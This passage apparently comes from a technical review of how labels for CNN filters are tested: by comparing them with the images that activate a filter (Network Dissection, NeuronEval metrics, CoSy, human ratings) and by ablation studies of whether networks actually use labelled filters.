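| Layer | Filters included | Human labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
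| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues say the result at conv1 was poor because Broden's colours and textures can describe only a minority of the filters there. The comparison was also biased towards the human labels, because it included only filters whose human label raters had already accepted once.

At conv5, raters accepted the labels of 71% of 194 filters, or about 138. The results leave out the layer's other 62 filters, so the share of the whole layer with an acceptable label could be from 54% to 78%. Bau and colleagues also don't report how often raters would accept a label taken from a different filter. In a network trained on scenes, a word like "building" might fit many filters' images by chance.

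Like the earlier ratings of top images, this test measures only recall, so it doesn't penalise labels that are too broad. Raters could reject "animal" as a label for a dog filter only if they also saw images of horses and birds that don't activate the filter.

### Misses and false alarms

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale and colleagues examined weaker responses as well as the strongest ones. They recorded how about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet responded to 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Most of these units are in fully connected layers, so they produce one number per image instead of a map.

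One such unit, number 1199 in the first fully connected layer, looks like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies when judged only by its 60 top images, 59 of which show monarchs. Those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the photographs, and another 72 don't activate the unit at all.

A lower threshold includes more monarch images but also more images of other things. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold with the largest gap between the shares of monarch images and other images above it. They report that more than 99% of the images above this threshold were not monarchs.

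Monarchs make up a low share of the unit's responses partly because only one photograph in 581 shows a monarch. Even a unit that responded to every monarch and to just 1% of the other images would respond to 1,241 monarchs and about 7,200 other images, so 85% of its responses would be false alarms. But rarity doesn't explain why the unit's 60 strongest responses miss 95% of the monarchs.

Gale and colleagues also tested filters that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus classes. These are the results for a VGG-16 trained on Places365:

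| Filter | IoU for "bus" | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | Buses among the top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 191 | 0.15 | 131.9 | 16.1 | 45 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |
| 333 | 0.08 | 101.7 | 17.5 | 24 |
| 145 | 0.07 | 75.5 | 12.5 | 19 |
| 113 | 0.06 | 62.8 | 9.1 | 12 |
| 443 | 0.04 | 59.3 | 8.1 | 12 |
| 131 | 0.04 | 54.0 | 5.9 | 8 |

A random sample of 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average, so even filter 131 has about 27 times as many buses in its top 100 images as expected by chance. Buses also activate every filter in the table about six to ten times as strongly as other images do. Yet for all but one of these filters, most of the top 100 images come from other classes.

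IoU ranks the VGG-16 filters fairly well, but not the filters in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The GoogLeNet filter with the highest IoU for buses (0.11) had no images labeled as buses among its top 100, while a filter with an IoU of 0.08 had 58. The test is a little too strict, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one class, so a bus in the background of a street scene would count as a false positive.

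Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they accept that this depends on the definition of "detector". Under one standard they consider reasonable, a filter is an object detector if, at some threshold, it responds to most images of the object and most of its responses are to that object. Of the top 100 images for filter 20, 53 show buses, which narrowly meets the second condition, but these are only 18% of all the bus images. "Bus" is a useful partial description of what activates this filter, but calling it a bus detector is an overstatement.

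### Predicting responses from example images

Most labels summarise the images that most activate a filter, so it helps to know how well people can predict the filter's responses from those images. In tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, people correctly chose which of two photographs activated a filter more about 80% of the time, regardless of the network's size or age.

More training data made no clear difference either. The units of a ResNet-50 trained on 400 million captioned images were no easier to predict than those of one trained on about a million ImageNet photographs. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, was also unrelated to how well people could predict their units from photographs. Participants did worse with artificial images generated to maximise a unit's response than with real photographs.

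The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two test photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs in tests of two networks, and the drop had already begun at the 99th percentile of activation. When participants had only the artificial images as a guide, they did little better than guessing. The units that were easiest to predict with the most extreme photographs were not reliably the easiest in the harder versions.

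The harder task might be unfair because a filter's strongest and slightly weaker responses could be to different things. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the activations form a single smooth peak with no separate bump at the top. But a filter that responds strongly to cats and slightly less to cars could also produce a smooth peak.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested no text labels, so their results can't be used to rank labelling methods. The results suggest that a label based on a unit's top images will often fail for images that activate the unit slightly less, since people struggled with those even when they could see the top images. The researchers also couldn't find a simple way to spot predictable units in advance. People's accuracy had no meaningful link to how rarely a unit was active or how concentrated its activation map was.

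### NeuronEval

These tests differ in form, but each compares when a filter responds with what the images show. Oikarinen and colleagues describe 19 earlier evaluation methods in these terms in a framework called NeuronEval, which has three main parts:

- The activation vector $a$ lists the filter's response to each of the $n$ probing images.
- The concept vector $c$ lists how likely each image is to show the concept, from 0 to 1. The values can come from annotators, existing labels or another model.
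- The metric is a formula that turns the two lists into one score.

The lists can also contain pixels instead of whole images, as in Network Dissection. The framework describes only what activates a filter, so finding out whether the network uses that filter still requires ablation.

Suppose six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a filter is active on the first three. Its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" is all ones.

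| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU gives the correct label, "pet", a higher score than all the others. Recall scores "animal" as high as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for any metric. In the missing-labels test, they take a label that fits a unit and randomly remove about half of its positive examples, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they randomly mark other images as positive until the number of positives doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound metric should give the altered label a lower score in both tests.

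Many metrics fail these tests when the concept is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a dog, and a filter is equally active on all 10 and inactive on the rest. The table lists some metrics' scores for the label "dog" before and after each change. Correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two vectors.

| Metric | Correct labels | Half missing | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
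| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| INVERT's score | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because nearly all the images show no dog and leave the filter inactive. INVERT's score compares images with the concept to images without it. The five dog images that lost their labels now count as images without dogs, but that group has 9,990 others, so they have almost no effect on the score.

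Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases in every test. Only five of the 18 metrics passed. They are the last five in this table, which gives the share of real units for which each metric's score fell.

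| Metric | Fell with labels missing | Fell with labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| INVERT's score | 52.8% | 100% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because IoU equals F1/(2 − F1). AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first, so it also depends on how active the filter is overall.

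Passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. The tests add and remove labels at random, while real mistakes often follow a pattern. For example, if "wheel" and "road" always appear together, no metric can separate them using labels for whole images.

The tests also don't show how high a score should be, so they support using IoU to compare labels but don't support the 0.04 cutoff. If a label's IoU drops from 0.05 to 0.03 when half its examples are removed, the drop is correct, but 0.05 may still be a poor match.

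### Units with a known function

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on units whose correct label is known, such as the outputs of a classifier. They used each metric to score every pair of unit and candidate label, then measured how consistently the correct pairs outscored the incorrect ones. The result is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one, and close to 0 if the scores are random.

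Correlation had the highest average score (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), IoU and F1 (both 0.81), precision (0.80) and recall (0.67). Precision scored almost as high as IoU despite failing the missing-labels test, so that test only roughly predicts how well a metric finds the right label.

Correlation probably beats IoU because IoU needs a threshold, which discards the strength of each response. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the best threshold for each setting using 5% of the units, but no single threshold suits every unit. Classifier outputs have no activation map, so IoU also has to count images instead of pixels. These scores therefore don't show how accurate Network Dissection's labels are for hidden filters, which may have no single correct label.

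### Testing labels on generated images

Labels in free text are harder to test because no dataset has examples of every phrase. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, get around this by generating the examples:

1. A text-to-image model draws a set of pictures from the label, typically 50.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and each activation map is averaged to give one number per image.
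3. The score works like INVERT's, comparing every generated picture with every control photograph, so 0.5 is chance.

They first checked the method on the outputs of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, while randomly chosen names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Then they used it to compare labelling methods on hidden units. In the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, INVERT's labels scored 0.96, CLIP-Dissect's 0.95 and MILAN's 0.44. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers.

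INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses labels by the same kind of score. MILAN produces phrases such as "white areas", which an image generator may not draw correctly. A low score can therefore mean either that the label is wrong or that the generated images don't match it.

CoSy also favours labels that are too narrow. Suppose a filter responds equally to all breeds of dog. The pictures generated for "dalmatian" activate it as much as those for "dog", so both labels get the same score. Poodles in the control photographs lower both scores equally. If the filter responds slightly more to dalmatians than to other dogs, "dalmatian" scores higher than "dog". "Animal" scores lower than either because the generated cats and horses don't activate the filter.

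Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this bias to missing labels, since CoSy counts only the generated pictures as examples of the concept, even if control photographs also show it. Checking every control photograph for the concept would fix the problem, but CoSy's main attraction is that it avoids this work.

Labelling methods that rely on generated images have similar limits. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and a text-to-image model to search for a label over several rounds. For a polysemantic filter, the search may find a label that covers only one of the things the filter responds to. The method also depends on both models having learned the concept, which is a problem for medical scans and satellite images.

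### Human ratings over the full range

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used human raters to estimate the correlation between a label and a unit's responses to all of ImageNet's validation photographs. Having three people check every photograph for one label would cost about $600.

Rating errors are just as serious. In a trial with known answers, raters were wrong 13% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 photographs show the concept, raters with that error rate would find about 44 of them and mistakenly mark about 6,500 others as showing it.

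To reduce the cost, the researchers showed raters only 90 photographs per label. They favoured photographs that were likely to affect the correlation most, based on the unit's activation and an automatic estimate of whether the concept was present. To correct for this uneven sampling, they gave less weight to photographs that were more likely to be picked. Without such a correction, correlation fails NeuronEval's extra-labels test when top images are mixed with random ones. The researchers also combined the ratings with the automatic estimates to reduce the effect of mistakes. With two raters per photograph, each label cost $0.72 to test.

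Even the best labels had low scores. For 100 units in the last group of layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50, Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, 0.21. This method fits labels to the whole range of activations instead of only the highest ones. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.18 and INVERT 0.16. Two newer methods based on large language models scored 0.17 and 0.13.

Oikarinen and colleagues had chosen these five methods with a cheaper test in which a model called SigLIP replaced the raters. That test also covered the methods that use Broden:

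| Method | Concepts in the label | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 1 | 0.12 |
| Formula for the strongest responses | 3 | 0.14 |
| One concept for each of five activation ranges | 5 | 0.10 |
| One formula for each of five activation ranges | 15 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.19 |
| Linear Explanations | 1 | 0.24 |

A correlation of 0.12 means that the label accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in a filter's responses, and 0.24 means about 6%. Using five three-concept formulas instead of one raised the score by only about 0.01, a small gain for a label five times as long. With one concept per range, the five labels together did worse than Network Dissection's single label.

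These scores probably understate how well Network Dissection works on the networks it suits best. Broden has no labels for animal species, which matter a great deal in the later layers of an ImageNet network. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the Broden-based methods might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on Places.

### Guarantees for labels

A score calculated from one sample of photographs could be different on another. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* provides bounds on this error by treating labelling as machine learning in reverse, a search for a label that matches a given filter rather than a network that matches given labels. Similar mathematics applies to both searches.

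Suppose we choose from $|C|$ concepts and count IoU over whole images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured IoU of every concept is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of its true value. Here $m$ is the number of images that activate the filter, show the concept or both. The proof assumes that the probing images are independent random draws from the population of interest.

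With Broden's 1,197 concepts, 95% confidence and 3,000 such images, $r$ is about 0.042, which is larger than Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04. Reducing $r$ to 0.01 would take about 54,000 images. The bound covers the worst case for all concepts at once, so typical errors should be smaller. We can't simply use the much larger number of pixels as $m$, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

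In the paper's simulations, accuracy settled near its true value with fewer images than the other metrics, but it fails both of NeuronEval's tests. When a concept is rare, accuracy is close to 1 for almost any filter that is rarely active, so it is easy to estimate but not very informative.

The paper's resampling test for stability can also give each filter a list of possible labels instead of one. After 100 reruns, the list includes just enough of the most common labels to cover at least 95 runs. It is short for a filter with a stable label and longer when labels are nearly tied. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's. This may be because Network Dissection uses the location of each response, though choosing from more candidate words would also make a method's labels less stable.

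The paper proves a lower bound on the chance that the list includes the right concept, but the bound holds only if that concept is among the candidates and scores higher than every other candidate by a fixed margin. The first condition fails, for example, if a filter responds to Chinese watermarks and the vocabulary doesn't include them. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all draw on the same photographs. Resampling therefore can't show what would happen with a different kind of photograph. When Ramaswamy and colleagues switched from ADE20K to Pascal, about half of the labels changed.

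### A checklist for testing a label

1. Held-out images: choose the label on one set of photographs and score it on another.
2. A chance baseline: shuffle the filter's activations among the photographs, repeat the whole search for a label and record the best score. The real label should score well above it.
3. Concept-free images: include photographs without the concept, especially ones with similar-looking things or the concept's usual surroundings, such as roads without cars. Report both precision and recall.
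4. Full-range activations: calculate the correlation over all the photographs, including those with weak responses or none.

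## Testing whether the network uses a labelled filter

A label can pass every check on this list even if the network doesn't use the filter, because the checks only compare the filter's responses with what the photographs show. Researchers test whether later layers use those responses by ablating the filter, which means replacing its output with a constant.

### The constant, the measure and the control

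To remove a filter, researchers usually replace its activations with zero. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed increasing numbers of filters from CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 and found that replacing activations with the filter's average reduced accuracy significantly more than replacing them with zero. A likely reason is that ReLU often sets activations to zero, so later layers are used to receiving zeros but rarely receive a weak response at every position. A fall in accuracy can therefore come from the replacement value as well as from the lost information.

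The result also depends on whether the researcher measures overall accuracy or the accuracy for each class. If every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. In a network with 365 scene classes, if removing a filter lowers one class's accuracy by 50 percentage points and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 50/365, or about 0.14 points.

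Removing any filter may lower accuracy, so the test needs a control. If ablating a filter labelled "bed" lowers accuracy on bedrooms by 5 points, and ablating a filter labelled "car" lowers it by the same amount, the label "bed" is weak evidence of what the network uses the filter for. Researchers have used random filters and random directions as controls.

### Class-selective filters and overall performance

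Morcos and colleagues tested whether filters that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a filter's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes, its selectivity is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Class selectivity is 0 if the filter responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Units were ablated one at a time, and the effect of each ablation was measured as the change in the network's loss on test images from all classes combined.

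In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective filters mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that focus on highly selective units may be misleading.

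A filter can match a concept without being very selective for any one class, though. Suppose a filter outlines trees perfectly, and half of 365 scene classes contain trees. If it averages 10 on those classes and 1 on the others, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is about 5.5 and its selectivity is only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results may not extend to it.

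### Losses in particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one filter barely changes overall accuracy, then measured the effect on each class. In an AlexNet trained on Places, they removed conv5 filter 115, which responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 filters, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

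Some of these losses must be due to chance, because Zhou and colleagues report only the largest loss among 365 classes for each filter. Suppose that removing an irrelevant filter changes the result for 10 of the 200 test images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely. The net change in a class would typically be about three images, but the worst class would lose about nine, or nearly 5 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain a loss of 5 points, but not one of 23 or 50.

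A control with random directions handles this problem better. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated the layer back. Picking the worst class inflates the measured effect just as much for random directions, yet removing filters still caused larger worst-class drops in accuracy in both AlexNet and ResNet-18. Like the earlier rotation experiment, this shows that filters are better units than random mixes, but it doesn't show that they are the best ones.

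They also removed filters in groups, building each group by repeatedly adding the filter whose removal would hurt a given class most. Removing five filters lowered a class's score by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random filters made almost no difference. They seem to have chosen the filters and measured the damage on the same images, so these losses are probably somewhat too high.

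Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a filter's IoU with every Broden concept, which class would lose the most accuracy if the filter were removed. They trained it on filters from three AlexNets and tested it on two more. It was correct for 198 of the 512 conv5 filters in the test networks (38.7%). A classifier given the filter's selectivity for each class instead of IoU was correct for 195 (38.1%). Concept scores therefore carry information about how the network uses a filter, but no more than a direct measure of which classes activate it.

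### A few filters for each scene

In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each scene, they ranked the filters by how much removing each one hurt recognition on the training images. They then removed groups of filters, without retraining the network, and measured accuracy on held-out photographs. These are the results for ski resorts:

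| Filters removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Naming all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important filters for a scene reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, close to chance, while removing all the other filters instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. The ranking came from separate images, so it can't reflect quirks of the test photographs. Overall accuracy changed little, which shows that the damage was specific to the scene.

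Bau and colleagues found the four filters whose removal most hurt the network's recognition of ski resorts, then looked at their labels, which were snow, mountains, houses and trees. These labels make sense for a ski resort, but "trees" and "houses" would have seemed just as sensible for a village or a park. A more convincing test would be to choose filters by their labels, predict which scenes the network would recognise less well without them, and then remove them.

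Bau and colleagues report that filters among the four most important for many scenes tended to have a higher IoU with their concept than filters that were among the top four for one scene or none. This suggests that the network relies more widely on filters that match concepts well. But the result is a correlation across filters, and something else, such as how strongly a filter responds, could raise both its IoU and the number of scenes it is important for.

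### Adding and removing objects in generated pictures

Image generators allow the stricter test. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from photographs. Its filters help create the picture, so a researcher can change the filters that have a given label and see whether the labelled object changes.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, measured this by forcing a set of filters $U$ off in one copy of a picture and on in another. Off means zero, and on means a fixed high value for the concept. The average causal effect on concept $c$ is

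$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where $s_c$ is 1 for pixels that a segmentation model labels as $c$ and 0 for others. If trees cover 30% of the pixels with the filters on and 4% with them off, the effect is 0.26. The researchers also divide by the concept's usual share of pixels so that they can compare rare and common concepts.

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues took a network that generates pictures of churches and picked the 20 filters in one layer with the highest IoU for trees. Setting these filters to zero removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Turning on 20 door filters added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window. The same change almost never added a door to a tree or the sky, so a filter's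 effect also depends on the surrounding content of the picture.

This is good evidence that the labels describe what the filters do, although nearly half of the tree pixels remained. In the 2018 study, sets of filters chosen to maximise the causal effect removed more trees than sets of the same size chosen by IoU. Some filters that overlap well with trees evidently contribute less to drawing them than other filters do.

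Some objects were hard to remove. Ablating 20 filters erased most people, curtains and windows from generated conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The researchers suggest that the generator has learned that conference rooms must have chairs and bedrooms must have windows. These objects might also depend on more than 20 filters, since another generator had 65 filters in one layer that matched sofas.

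For trees and doors, the published descriptions don't mention removing or activating random filters as a control. The 2018 study did use random filters as a control for 20 filters that people had linked to visual glitches. Removing those 20 filters improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while removing 20 random filters left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random control.

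### Training networks with less selective filters

Ablation tests whether a trained network depends on a filter, but another network might do the same task without any such filter. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the usual classification loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

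A negative $\alpha$ penalises filters that favour one class, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards them. Selectivity is measured with the index from the 2018 ablation study, averaged over the convolutional layers. For every setting, 20 copies of each network were trained.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Lowering it further to 0.12 returned accuracy to about its original level. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20, and a VGG-16 lost 0.5 points when its selectivity fell by a factor of five. Raising selectivity was far more harmful. Even the smallest increase significantly lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25%.

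The networks might have kept their selectivity but spread it over several filters. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of filters with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. This exception matters because most object detectors are in the last layers, where single filters could have low selectivity even though combinations of them are highly selective.

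### Which results conflict

Most of these experiments answer different questions.

| Study | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Do class-selective filters matter more to overall performance? | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Does removing one filter hurt particular classes? | Yes, often by more than 10 points |
| Bau and colleagues (2020) | Do a few filters account for most of a network's ability to recognise a scene? | Yes, about 20 of 512 |
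| Leavitt and Morcos | Does a network need class-selective filters to classify well? | Largely not |

The answers are compatible because a network trained without a wheel filter could recognise bicycles by combining other filters, but a network that has learned a wheel filter fails on bicycles without it. Zhou and colleagues reproduce the 2018 result for overall accuracy, since removing their more selective filters also reduced overall accuracy less. They disagree with Morcos and colleagues about what this result implies. The large accuracy losses on individual classes support Zhou and colleagues' view that selective filters are worth studying.

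Averaging over many classes doesn't explain the lack of a relationship in CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. A loss of 50 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points unless other classes improved. Another possible explanation is batch normalisation, which the 2018 CNNs normally used. Morcos and colleagues found that it made filters less selective and networks less sensitive to losing them, and Zhou and colleagues found that it reduced the worst-class losses in AlexNet.

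Two results also seem to conflict on whether filters with a higher IoU matter more to the network. In the AlexNet, removing filters with a higher IoU reduced overall accuracy less. In the VGG-16, filters with a higher IoU were important to more scenes, which should make them matter more overall. The results could both be right, because the networks differ and ranking among the top four filters for a scene doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost when a filter is removed. Running both analyses on one network would settle whether they conflict.

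### Labels as predictions of mistakes

In one of two other tests, Mu and Andreas took the ResNet-18 whose filters they had labelled with logical formulas and measured its accuracy on inputs that activate each filter. Accuracy tended to be higher for filters with better-matching formulas (correlation 0.31).

A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation between filters, and this test doesn't change the network. Filters that match "toilet" or "bathtub" would mostly be active in bathrooms. If bathrooms are easy to recognise, accuracy will be high when those filters are active, whether or not the network uses them. A clear label also doesn't mean that a unit is useful. The same test on a language model gave a correlation of −0.60, because the units with the clearest labels responded to superficial cues, such as the word "nobody".

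Their other test changes the photograph. For each scene class, they found the filters in the last convolutional layer with the largest weights for that class, read the formulas and edited an image to match or contradict one of them:

- A filter for water that isn't blue contributes to "swimming hole". Making the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto", also in several other networks.
- A filter that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", but not in all the other networks.

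Predicting these changes from a formula is impressive, but Mu and Andreas show only a few successes and give no success rate. When they varied the size and position of the pasted object, the igloo edit worked quite reliably, while an edit meant to turn "street" into "fire escape" was less reliable. Objects that were too small left the network's prediction unchanged.

An igloo also activates many other filters, so the new prediction might not depend on the labelled one. A researcher could both paste in the igloo and ablate the filter. If the prediction went back to "corridor", that would be evidence that the filter caused the change. Pasting in an unrelated object of the same size would show how easily any edit changes the prediction. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof.

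### Objections to ablation

Ablation can put a network into a state that no photograph produces. A wheel filter may often output zero, but perhaps never when the filters for spokes, tyres and handlebars are all highly active. Errors in that state may be weak evidence of how the network normally works. Removing random filters as a control partly reduces this concern, because it also creates unnatural states but did almost no harm in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Trying several replacement values would also help.

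Ablation can put a network in a very unusual state, which makes its failures harder to interpret than its successes. With 492 of 512 filters set to zero, the VGG-16 still recognised ski resorts almost as well as before, which is hard to explain unless the remaining 20 filters carry most of the relevant information. Its failure on other scenes could be due to lost information, the unusual state or both.

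Another approach is to change the input instead of the filters. Bau and colleagues made tiny changes to 1,000 photographs that caused the VGG-16 to misclassify them. The filters whose responses changed most were those that ablation had ranked as most important for the original class and the new one. This agreement supports the ranking without setting any filter to zero, although some agreement is inevitable because the changes had to affect something the output depends on. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) also avoids removing filters. It introduces a measure called conductance, which divides credit for a prediction among the input features and calculates how much of that credit flows through a given hidden unit.

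Removing one filter at a time can also hide the importance of duplicate filters. Suppose a network recognises 80% of bicycles and has two wheel filters, A and B. Without A it still recognises 80%, without B it recognises 78%, and without either it recognises 30%. Testing the filters one at a time would suggest that wheels hardly matter, because the remaining filter supplies the missing information even though no weights change. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues in which removing single units made selectivity seem unimportant, but removing units cumulatively suggested that it was beneficial.

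Removing a group of filters reveals duplicates only if the group contains all of them. Zhou and colleagues' step-by-step search might miss A and B, because removing either one does little damage while the other remains. A researcher who has labels can instead remove all the filters labelled "wheel" at once and compare the result with that of removing equally large groups with other labels.

The importance of each filter also depends on the order of removal. Removing A loses nothing if it goes first and 48 points if it goes second, while removing B loses 2 points if it goes first and 50 if it goes second. Averaging over both orders gives 24 points for A and 26 for B, which add up to the full loss of 50. Networks with hundreds of filters have too many orders to try, so researchers have to sample them. Morcos and colleagues averaged over ten random orders when they measured how quickly networks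 failed as they lost more filters.

Retraining after an ablation doesn't solve these problems, because the network can learn to do without the missing filter. Bau and colleagues note that networks can recover their accuracy through retraining even after losing many filters. Retraining therefore tests whether a filter is replaceable, not whether the original network used it.

### Ablating a concept vector

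The same test can apply to a concept vector. Oikarinen and colleagues count any single number that a network computes from its input as a unit, including the response of a direction or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. To ablate a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher subtracts the part of the layer's activations that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$$

Suppose a wheel vector has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two filters whose values are 5 and 10. Its response is 10, so ablating the vector's direction subtracts 10 times each weight, or 8 from the first filter and 6 from the second, which leaves −3 and 4. The wheel response is now 0.8 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 0. But a layer that ends in ReLU never produces −3, so unlike setting a filter to zero, removing a direction can create values that are impossible in the original network. TCAV largely avoids this because it measures the effect of only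 a tiny step along the vector, though that may differ from the effect of removing the concept.

If the wheel vector also encodes roads, ablating it could lower accuracy on bicycles by removing information about roads. A researcher can check this by testing the network on photographs of bicycles indoors and of roads without vehicles. The 2026 DUNE experiment used a similar check, counting how many other objects stayed in a caption.
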